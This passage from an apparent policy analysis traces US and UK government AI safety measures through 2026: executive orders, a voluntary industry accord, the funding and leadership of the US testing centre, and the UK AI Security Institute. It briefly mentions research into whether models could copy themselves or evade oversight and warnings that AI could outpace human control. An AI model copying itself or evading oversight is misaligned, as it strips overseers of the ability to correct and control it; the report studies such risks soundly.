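Biden's order required companies to report but left most of the testing to them. Trump's order has the government test models, but only those that companies choose to submit. The order also specifies that these provisions do not authorize any compulsory licence or approval before release. Officials probably learn more from testing a model themselves than from reading a company's report, but the companies with the most to hide can decline to take part.

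The threshold has also changed, and now depends on what a model can do rather than how much computing went into it, so it should stay useful longer than a fixed number of operations. But it covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. Because the process is classified, outsiders also can't easily check which models, if any, the NSA has designated.

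Two more documents followed on 29 September. Executive Order 14434 directed agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order has almost no bearing on safety. It changes the terminology but not the scope of federal law, according to an alert by the law firm Wiley, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). It could still lead to legislation, since it gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

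The other document was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of commitments by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (later lists include xAI's parent company, SpaceX). Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

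On 4 October Trump announced a task force to follow this up, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and so has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risks and discussed no new laws or rules. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar incidents. The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate late notification but announced no penalty for it.

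The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and to "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

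The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and they will start before the companies are required to have standards to audit against. A larger gap is that nobody has yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls are supposed to monitor, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) noted in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制*.

### How the Accord compares with the 2023 pledges

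| | 2023 pledges | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | 6 companies, 5 of which had signed in 2023 |
| Legal force | None | None |
| Who checks compliance | Nobody in particular | An internal team, an auditor the company hires, and a board committee |
| Deadlines | None | Four firm dates and one aim, all set in December |
| Relation to law | A stopgap until regulation | A vague reference to future laws or regulations |

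The Accord is no more binding than the 2023 pledges were. Trump's phrase "morally binding" has no legal meaning, and the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the Accord "nonbinding". The government might be able to sue a company that misled consumers about its safety practices, but that power comes from ordinary consumer protection law, not from the Accord or the pledges. Little holds companies to such promises. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic removed the 2023 pledges from a page on its website, and said it still stood by them only after an outside group noticed.

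Monitoring is the clearest improvement. In 2023 the companies promised outside testing of their models, but no outsider had the job of checking whether they kept their other promises. The Accord gives that job to auditors the companies choose. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The objection seems right for now, because neither the minimum standards nor the areas they should cover have been defined yet. Auditors with a narrow brief could still find real problems, and whether the public hears of them will depend on what the auditors are allowed to publish.

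The deadlines are an improvement too, mainly because outsiders can see whether a company has missed one. All of them fall after the first week of December 2026, so there is no record yet of whether the companies meet them.

### Two readings of the return to pledges

Trump's return to measures like Biden's is evidence that government attention to frontier AI will last. He campaigned against Biden's order, revoked it at once and promised to remove burdens on the industry. Within 17 months his own order had the NSA measuring models' cyber abilities, much as Biden's security memorandum had asked, and within 21 he wanted outside auditors. He had no partisan reason to rebuild these measures, which suggests that governments keep arriving at similar ones because of the problem itself. The White House also kept adding to its policy during 2026, from voluntary testing in June to dated commitments in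 December.

The same events are also consistent with a repeated shallow response. Basu describes the Accord as Washington's answer to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and Downs's cycle of public attention would predict a rush of activity after alarming events. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Biden's pledges led to mandatory reporting within about three months of their announcement, whereas Trump's have led to a task force and a timetable. Research on executive orders finds that task forces are among the easiest things for presidents to reverse.

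Both readings are partly right, one about attention and the other about commitment. Attention to frontier AI survived a change of party, or at least returned quickly after one. Commitment has not grown with it, and White House policy has less legal force than it had at the end of 2023, when developers above the threshold had a binding legal duty. The lasting-attention reading would be much stronger if the task force's work led to an enforceable rule, or if the audits continued through a year without a major incident. If the deadlines slip quietly once news coverage fades, the shallow reading will look stronger.

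### The indicators at the three dates

At the end of 2023, legal basis was the most informative indicator for this case, together with Trump's public promise to revoke the order. Money and staff would have added little, because an executive order cannot spend more than Congress has appropriated (Congressional Research Service, *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, 2024), and this one mostly gave extra work to existing agencies. The ladder's ranking of orders above pledges was slightly wrong here, since the 2023 pledges outlasted the order on paper because no new president needed to revoke them.

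| Indicator | End of 2023 | February 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Pledges by 15 companies; an order that used the Defense Production Act to compel reports | Order revoked; pledges still on paper; diffusion rule issued, with most duties not yet in force | An order setting up voluntary testing; a non-binding Accord with dates; no reporting duty on developers from either |
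| Money | None attached to the order or the pledges | None | None of its own; the June order depends on available appropriations |
| People | Tasks spread across existing agencies | New White House team reviewing the old one's work | A task force whose chair also runs national intelligence; company-hired auditors due by 31 December |
| Survival across a change of government | Untested, with a leading candidate promising revocation | The order failed in name; the reporting duty went with it | Government testing continues in a new form; the 2026 measures have not yet faced a new president |
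| Legislative activity | Neither measure needed a vote | Revocation needed no vote | Science adviser asked to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence"; the Accord only hints at later laws |

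## The US AI Safety Institute and its successors

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked the order, but the institute still exists and has been renamed twice. It has never had its own statute, and Congress has given it about $10 million a year since fiscal 2024. Its history includes evidence of both shallow and durable government attention. In April 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to more than double the institute's budget, and in the same month it fired the institute's director within days of hiring him.

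### Three names

The Department of Commerce put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of about 2,500 staff that develops measurement methods and technical standards for American industry. The department created the institute by its own decision and could close it the same way. The institute's founding tasks were to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, write guidance on authenticating AI-made content, and give researchers environments in which to test for risks. It had no power to compel anyone. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their new models before and after release. By the end of that year it had tested one model from each company with its British counterpart and published the results.

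In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, he also changed its mandate to focus more on national security and foreign models. CAISI kept its voluntary agreements with companies and continued to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. That September it published a long evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

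The second renaming followed Trump's "super intelligence" order of September 2026. NIST adopted the term within a day, retitling its AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), by 30 September. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

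In Lewis's data on federal agencies, neither renaming would count as a closure. The centre has kept the same parent agency, so formally it has survived without interruption. The changes that matter are in its funding, leadership and output.

### Money requested, appropriated and authorised

Press reports put the centre's budget at $10 million, $15 million or $27 million, depending on what they include. The US fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

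| Fiscal year | Requested by the president | Appropriated by Congress | Authorised for the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nothing; the request came before the institute existed | $10 million | Nothing |
| 2025 | Nearly $50 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| 2026 | A cut of $325 million to NIST as a whole | Up to $10 million | Nothing |
| 2027 | $27 million | Undecided; stopgap funding until 11 December 2026 | Nothing yet; a House bill would authorise $20 million |

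FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* confirms that the fiscal 2026 appropriation was the same as in each of the previous two years. The appropriation has therefore not grown since Congress first made it, and inflation has reduced its value.

Congress protected NIST from the cuts that Trump proposed for fiscal 2026. A House subcommittee rejected the $325 million reduction and raised the agency's budget instead, MeriTalk reported. The final bill passed the House by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, and Trump signed it on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The statement that accompanies the law, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, instructs NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million is for work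 through the centre. The instructions set no minimum for the centre, so NIST could spend less than $10 million on it and still follow them.

IFP estimates that the centre could spend $15 million in fiscal 2026. It counts the full $10 million plus half of a separate $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology, because the loan covered both fiscal 2025 and 2026. Officials approved the loan before the centre became CAISI, for a narrower purpose that included building tools to evaluate AI models. IFP includes the loan because that purpose matches the centre's current work. NIST's accounts for fiscal 2025 show $4.3 million from the agency that runs the fund, which is close to half of the loan and may be its first instalment.

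The loan period ended on 30 September 2026. Unless other money has replaced the loan, the centre's operating budget fell by about a third the next day without a vote to cut it. In November, AP put the budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's.

### The fiscal 2027 request

The $27 million in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* consists of a base that NIST puts at $11 million and a $16 million increase. Of the increase, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats. The other $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models, while "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

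The increase stands out because the administration wanted to shrink the rest of the agency. It asked for $854 million for NIST, down from $1,847 million. About two-thirds of that drop came from removing one-year local projects that Congress had added, but the request also cut research on quantum technology and biotechnology by about a third each. AI was the only programme at NIST with a proposed increase beyond inflation, and the centre was to receive the whole increase.

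IFP notes that officials prepared the request before spring 2026, when the cyberattack capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alarmed Washington. The request is therefore good evidence of interest that did not depend on a scare. It was still modest by IFP's standards. IFP estimated that a minimal centre, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would need $26 million a year, and that doing everything in Trump's AI Action Plan would take $84 million. IFP campaigns for more funding, and its larger figure rests on assumptions about staffing and pay, so that figure is best treated as a rough guide.

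Congress had not settled the matter by early December. The House committee approved its spending bill for NIST and other agencies by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (fedbudgetguy, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*) and reported it two days later as *H.R. 8845* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would give NIST $725 million for research outside local projects, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That is $119 million less than in fiscal 2026 and almost exactly what Trump requested. A larger budget for the centre would have to come out of that smaller total.

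The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its draft until 12 November. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no amount for the centre. A week later, Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reported that negotiations were continuing and that the stopgap funding law was due to expire on 11 December. Such laws normally continue spending at about the previous year's rate.

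The administration could have moved money to the centre without waiting for Congress because, as IFP points out, NIST's leaders have discretion over roughly 70 percent of the agency's main research account. The "up to $10 million" wording may have limited how much they could move. Still, AP's figures showed no sign by November that they had moved any.

### Staff and leadership

NIST's budget gives staff numbers for its AI work as a whole but not for the centre alone. In fiscal 2025 that work had 81 posts and 67 full-time-equivalent staff. The plan for fiscal 2026 was 93 posts and 82 staff, and the request for fiscal 2027 was 127 and 111. All 34 additional posts requested for fiscal 2027 were for expanding the centre, and most were for research scientists, evaluators, engineers and cyber specialists.

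The centre must be small. IFP assumes that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that price, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing power or outside contracts.

Low pay makes the new technical jobs hard to fill. NIST budgeted salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000 for them, far below what leading AI companies pay for similar skills. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that it needed to attract talented people for "tours of duty". Staff on a tour of duty are supposed to leave after a few years, so high turnover at the centre would not by itself show that the government had lost interest.

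Turnover at the top is harder to explain away. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since, according to the AP report. The acting director, Arvind Raman, also runs NIST, so the centre gets only part of his time. He is a mechanical engineer whom the Senate confirmed as head of NIST on 18 May, according to the House Science Committee's hearing paper *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). AP also reports other departures but doesn't say how many.

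### The halt to publishing and the line to the White House

By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. It had still not resumed when AP's story appeared on 8 November. The halt is awkward for the administration because NIST's budget document sets a target of eight published reports on frontier models in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October, and four even if Congress refuses the requested funding increase.

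The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre, so the reason is unclear. Without a permanent director, the centre may have had nobody with both the time and the authority to approve reports. Some of the work may also have become secret, like the cyber testing under Trump's June order, or officials may have preferred not to publish results that embarrassed American companies. A leadership gap would end when someone filled the job, but a decision to keep results secret could last for years.

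The centre may well still be testing models, and unpublished results have some value because officials and developers can act on them. But outsiders can no longer judge the quality of the testing or check a company's claims about its model against the government's findings.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told AP that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

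The optimistic view has some support, since Trump's attention to AI risk grew during 2026 and an office with no director and $10 million has little influence of its own. Contact with the White House is also normal for a body whose findings bear on national security. The greater danger is that this contact is informal, with no published rule on what the White House may ask for or change. If the optimists are right, the centre should get a larger appropriation and a permanent director within a year or so. If the critics are right, it may gain money while its published findings stay rare or become uniformly favourable to American companies.

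### Attempts to put the centre into law

The institute's supporters recognized early that its legal basis was weak. In 2024, committees in both chambers of Congress approved bills to establish the institute in statute, and that October more than 60 companies, universities and advocacy groups urged Congress to pass one before the session ended. Neither bill passed, and both lapsed in January 2025.

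Outside groups continued to support the centre after it was renamed. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation led a letter from 26 organisations asking for more money for NIST and the centre (ARI 2026). OpenAI also called for more support. The centre therefore has a small, organised group of supporters, including at least one company whose models it tests. Their support helps it survive, but companies may like the centre partly because working with it is voluntary, and they could oppose it if Congress gave it power over them.

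The bill that has gone furthest is H.R. 9363, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, which is twice the current appropriation but less than the $27 million Trump had requested. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. The committee chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but worried about harming the bill's chances. The senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment.

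An authorisation provides no money, but the low figure could still matter. House rules let members object to spending above the authorised level, so a $20 million authorisation could make it harder to appropriate $27 million. However, the House often waives such rules.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the centre a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and require it to evaluate American and foreign models, with companies taking part voluntarily. Commerce could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. The cap applies only to these special hires, and Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove it. The centre would have no power to regulate, and no level of government could use information a company shared with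 it to regulate that company's related activities. The section would expire five years after enactment.

Three other texts would also codify the centre:

| Text | What it would do for the centre | Last recorded step by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026 (Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell) | Create it in law with 17 functions, mostly voluntary standards and best practices | Introduced |
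| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 (Obernolte and Lori Trahan) | Create it in law and have it analyse independent audits of frontier developers | Discussion draft of 2 June |
| H.R. 8516 (Representative Ted Lieu) | Create it in law as part of a broad AI bill | Introduced |

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) describes a different kind of body from the one in Obernolte's bill. Its stated mission is to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices, and the section on the centre specifies no funding amount. Of these bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would give the centre the most important role, because the audits it analysed would be part of a wider set of rules for frontier developers. But the draft would also override state laws on AI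 model development, so passing the centre's statute would depend on a much more divisive question.

None of the four bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, as the 2024 bills did. The most likely remaining route this session is for congressional leaders to attach the centre's text to a larger bill that has to pass.

### What survived, and whether a statute would have helped

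The centre was renamed but still performs a good part of its original function. It began by testing frontier models with the companies' cooperation, and the administration was still requesting funding for that work in 2026. Its mandate is now narrower, with more weight on security threats and foreign competitors than on AI's effects on society. By August 2026 it had stopped publishing its test findings, which had been its most visible function. It is also no longer central to federal testing, because the June order gave the lead to other agencies.

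A statute like H.R. 9363 would have prevented few of these losses. The commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, so the April firing would have been just as easy. The bill sets a three-month deadline for appointing the first director but none for filling later vacancies. Publishing evaluations would be optional, since the bill provides only that the director "may" release them. The director would also have a formal seat in White House discussions of AI policy and the right to send advice directly to the National Security Council, which would make the present relationship with the White House more transparent but no less close.

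The bill would have protected the centre's existence, its list of duties and its name. Commerce could not have closed it or stopped evaluations entirely without breaking the law. An annual report to Congress on budget, goals and staffing gaps would have revealed problems sooner, and the committees that wrote the statute would have had more reason to defend the centre. These protections would help if a future administration were hostile, but they would have done less in 2026, when the administration wanted a bigger centre and still left it without a permanent head.

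A stronger bill would give the director a fixed term, which Lewis linked to longer survival. It would also require a published summary of each evaluation, with exceptions for secrets, and set a deadline for filling vacancies. Each addition would make the bill harder to pass, and the unanimous committee vote was probably easier to win because the bill requires so little.

### The indicators at the three dates

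At the end of 2023, an observer could have correctly inferred from the institute's weak legal basis that a new administration could change it at will, but would also have expected it to close, which did not happen. Funding has been the least informative indicator, because the appropriation was $10 million both in 2024, when the institute published its tests, and in late 2026, when the centre published nothing. Leadership changes came before other signs of change. Kelly left about four months before the first renaming, and the April 2026 firing came before Congress began asking about the missing reports. The timing of Kelly's departure may mean little, though, because new administrations often replace an agency's head and its mandate together.

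| Indicator | End of 2023 | February 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A Commerce Department decision | The same; Trump had revoked the executive order it supported | The same; no codification bill enacted |
| Money | No appropriation yet | $10 million in fiscal 2024; stopgap funding for 2025 | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026; $27 million requested for 2027; stopgap funding until 11 December |
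| People | No director yet | First director leaving | Acting director who also runs NIST; 34 new posts requested but not funded |
| Survival across a change of government | Untested | Still open, a few weeks into the new administration | Third name; narrower mandate; testing still official policy but no published evaluations |
| Legislative activity | Too new for a codification bill to have advanced | Two committee-approved bills had lapsed | One bill through committee unanimously; two more introduced and one in draft |

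## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has the same weak legal basis as its American counterpart but far more money and staff. No statute established it, and no law obliges a company to let it test a model. Even so, it has continued its main work through a change of governing party, Andy Burnham's arrival as prime minister in July 2026, and the abolition of the ministry it belonged to. Over the same period, Labour promised a binding law on the most powerful models but did not pass one.

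### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a taskforce on large general-purpose models, with an initial £100 million. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, started in June, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) employed one full-time frontier AI researcher. That November the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which was to test advanced models, do basic research on safety, and share what it learned with other governments, companies and academics. The government promised to keep funding at the 2024/25 level until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money.

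Labour won the July 2024 general election under Keir Starmer and kept both the institute and its chair. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflected a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that its work "won't change", and Hogarth said that it had focused on security from the start.

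They were mostly right. The founding plans had included testing for harms to society, and within that, work on bias lost priority. But the institute remained interested in models that might escape human control, a subject that an agency concerned only with crime and terrorism could have dropped. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from misuse. The institute's website still lists research on whether models behave as intended, whether they could copy themselves or evade oversight, and how they influence people's views.

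The institute has also kept publishing, whereas the US centre had stopped by August 2026. By January 2026 the UK institute had tested 30 frontier models, according to the government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). Its published work included a report on trends in frontier AI, ten papers at a leading machine learning conference and a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*. In a later study of hacking ability, it found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

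### Budget

| Decision | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of the taskforce, April 2023 | £100 million | No yearly breakdown |
| Budget for 2025/26 | £66 million | One year |
| Spending Review, June 2025 | £240 million | £60 million a year, 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| Announcement before the Budget, October 2026 | £120 million extra | Not stated |

The yearly figures come from the research spending plans that DSIT published in October 2025. Even £60 million a year is about eight times the US centre's budget.

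Ministers presented the £240 million as money to "expand" the institute's work. A DSIT footnote describes it as enough "to maintain current operations", which is closer to the truth. The yearly amount fell by 9 percent from 2025/26 and then stayed flat in cash terms. With inflation at 2 percent, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. Until October 2026, then, Labour was praising the institute while planning to slowly reduce its funding in real terms.

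The extra £120 million announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reverses this. If it covers the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year, about 50% more than in 2025/26. If it covers a longer period, the annual increase will be smaller.

A four-year settlement is a stronger commitment than the yearly appropriations that the US centre depends on. This one runs to March 2030, after the latest possible date for the next general election. But the plan is not binding. Parliament still has to approve the money each year, and DSIT described its figures as a guide and kept the right to move money away from work that was not delivering results. A new government could also hold its own spending review within months.

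### Staff, pay and leadership

The institute had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and more than 100 by January 2026. The government set up a recruitment team, with people from companies such as Google DeepMind, to work like a private search firm. Recruits included former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Normal civil service pay would have made it very difficult to recruit technical staff. In 2025 the institute advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, made up of a standard salary plus a "technical talent allowance". That is still far less than the leading AI companies pay. The institute can also offer access to unreleased models and priority use of public supercomputers, which few employers outside those companies can match.

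Hogarth chaired the institute under both parties, but the posts below him have changed hands. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, led it for a time as interim director. Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI, was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By November the institute had two directors, Burnikell and Henry de Zoete, who had been Sunak's adviser on AI in 2023. Both directors signed its public *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

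This is a fair amount of turnover for one year, and it is too early to know how much the loss of Leung's full-time work will matter. The US centre also lost its directors, but it had far fewer senior people to continue the work.

### A unit that ministers can close

The institute is part of a ministry and has no separate legal existence. When it hired outside researchers to help test models' cyber abilities, DSIT's tender notice, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, named the ministry as the contracting authority and described the institute as a directorate within it. Kyle renamed the institute in a speech and, according to his letter, "instructed" it to test both open and closed models, and a minister could close it just as informally.

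Developers give the institute access to their models voluntarily. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, explains that a developer need not show the institute a new model before release or tell it about incidents. It adds that if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, the company's view prevails. The institute therefore has to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests. That may make it more cautious about what it publishes, though there is no direct evidence that it has been.

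Burnham's first days in office showed how little protection the legal position gives. He became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and dissolved DSIT the next day, according to Huxiu's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026). Parliament did not vote on the change first. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned the institute and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026) reports that in September the government had still not reassigned some other parts of DSIT.

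The lack of a statute left the institute exposed but also let Burnham move it closer to the centre of government within days. A statutory body would have been harder to abolish, but changing its duties might have required legislation.

### The law promised in 2024

British governments announce their legislative plans in the King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament. Sunak's last one, in November 2023, contained no AI bill and promised only that Britain would lead international discussions on AI safety. In February 2024 his government accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI but thought it was too early to do so.

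Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July weakened this to a promise to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and the accompanying list of bills included none on AI. In November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said a law would come within a year, make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. That law would have given the institute most of the legal standing it lacked.

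The government said in January 2025 that it would consult on the proposals. The next month the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year while ministers prepared a broader bill that would also cover copyright. The passage on regulation and safety in the January 2026 progress report covers the institute, funding for regulators and schemes for trying out AI products under supervision, but does not mention a frontier AI bill. The session of Parliament that began in 2026 has not produced one.

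Two parliamentary committees then pressed the government to act. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The government had two months to answer its 20 recommendations (Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The proposed bill would be much wider than the one Labour had promised, since the committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and access to redress. The business committee's report of 18 November was closer to Labour's promised bill. It identified ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of any power to demand access to models, require incident reports or halt a release.

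Burnham responded to the growing concern on 30 November, in evidence to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He proposed four principles, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- Humans can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
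- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and dangerous capabilities stay out of the wrong hands.

Burnham wants to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked the institute to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. *Business Quarter* reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British bill.

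There is a reasonable case for that order. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and if they found a British law burdensome, they might delay releases in Britain or stop cooperating with the institute. But G20 agreements are not legally binding, so Britain would still need a statute to make any company comply. Britain also does not have to wait for a G20 agreement before legislating on incidents. The government is already passing a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that requires essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with fines for failing to comply. Burnham's second principle sets out something similar for AI developers, but it is voluntary.

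Burnham's position on legislation in late 2026 is close to Sunak's in 2023, with international talks first and a domestic law later. But ministers have now been promising the law for more than two years.

### Why the institute survived and the bill did not

The institute may have survived because its budget paid for expertise that made it useful to whichever party was in power. Alternatively, the Conservatives and Labour may both have happened to support it, so neither government wanted to close it.

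The evidence for usefulness is strongest in 2026. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by the business committee's chair, shows the prime minister quoting at length from the institute's letter. The letter warned, with much uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham named the institute's advice as one source of the new policy and called it a "global asset". He was preparing to chair the G20, and a hundred people who could test the models under discussion were clearly useful to him.

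The same transcript supports the other explanation, cross-party agreement, because Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute. One of the institute's directors under the Labour government is also a former Sunak adviser. With this kind of agreement, even a much weaker body might have survived. The US centre survived a more hostile change of party with far less money. Ordinary British practice may also explain part of the institute's survival, given Greasley and Hanretty's finding on changes of governing party.

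DSIT's abolition somewhat supports the view that the institute has lasted because it is useful. Sunak created the ministry in 2023, Labour kept and enlarged it in 2024, and its research budget for 2025/26 was £13.9 billion. Cross-party acceptance and money did not save DSIT, but the institute emerged from the abolition in a stronger position. The comparison is imperfect because British prime ministers often reorganise ministries and usually keep the work going elsewhere. But Burnham had to decide where each part of DSIT belonged, and he put the institute next to his own office.

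The lack of a bill also suggests that the institute lasted because ministers found it useful, rather than because of a shared conviction about the risks. By 2024 both parties accepted that Britain would need a law at some point, but they disagreed about when, and their agreement produced nothing binding. A bill would take up parliamentary time and risk a quarrel with American companies and their government, while the institute gives ministers advice and standing abroad at a modest cost. If so, the institute's future is less secure, because it could lose support quickly if its findings became inconvenient.

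So far the two explanations have mostly predicted the same events. Their predictions would differ if power passed to a party with no stake in the original agreement, such as Reform UK, which has never governed. If that government cut the institute in its first spending review, agreement was probably the main reason the institute had lasted. If it arrived sceptical but kept the institute after using its advice, usefulness was probably the main reason. A test could come sooner if companies withdrew access to their models, or many senior researchers left, while the main parties still supported the institute. Continued funding would then be evidence for agreement, and a fall in funding would be evidence for usefulness.

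### The indicators at the three dates

At the end of 2023, the institute's funding and staffing predicted its future better than its legal basis, which alone would have suggested that it was as fragile as the US centre. The promise of funding to the end of the decade was especially informative, although most people expected the government that made it to lose the next election. Legislative activity was misleading in early 2025, when a binding law seemed closer than it was.

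| Indicator | End of 2023 | February 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
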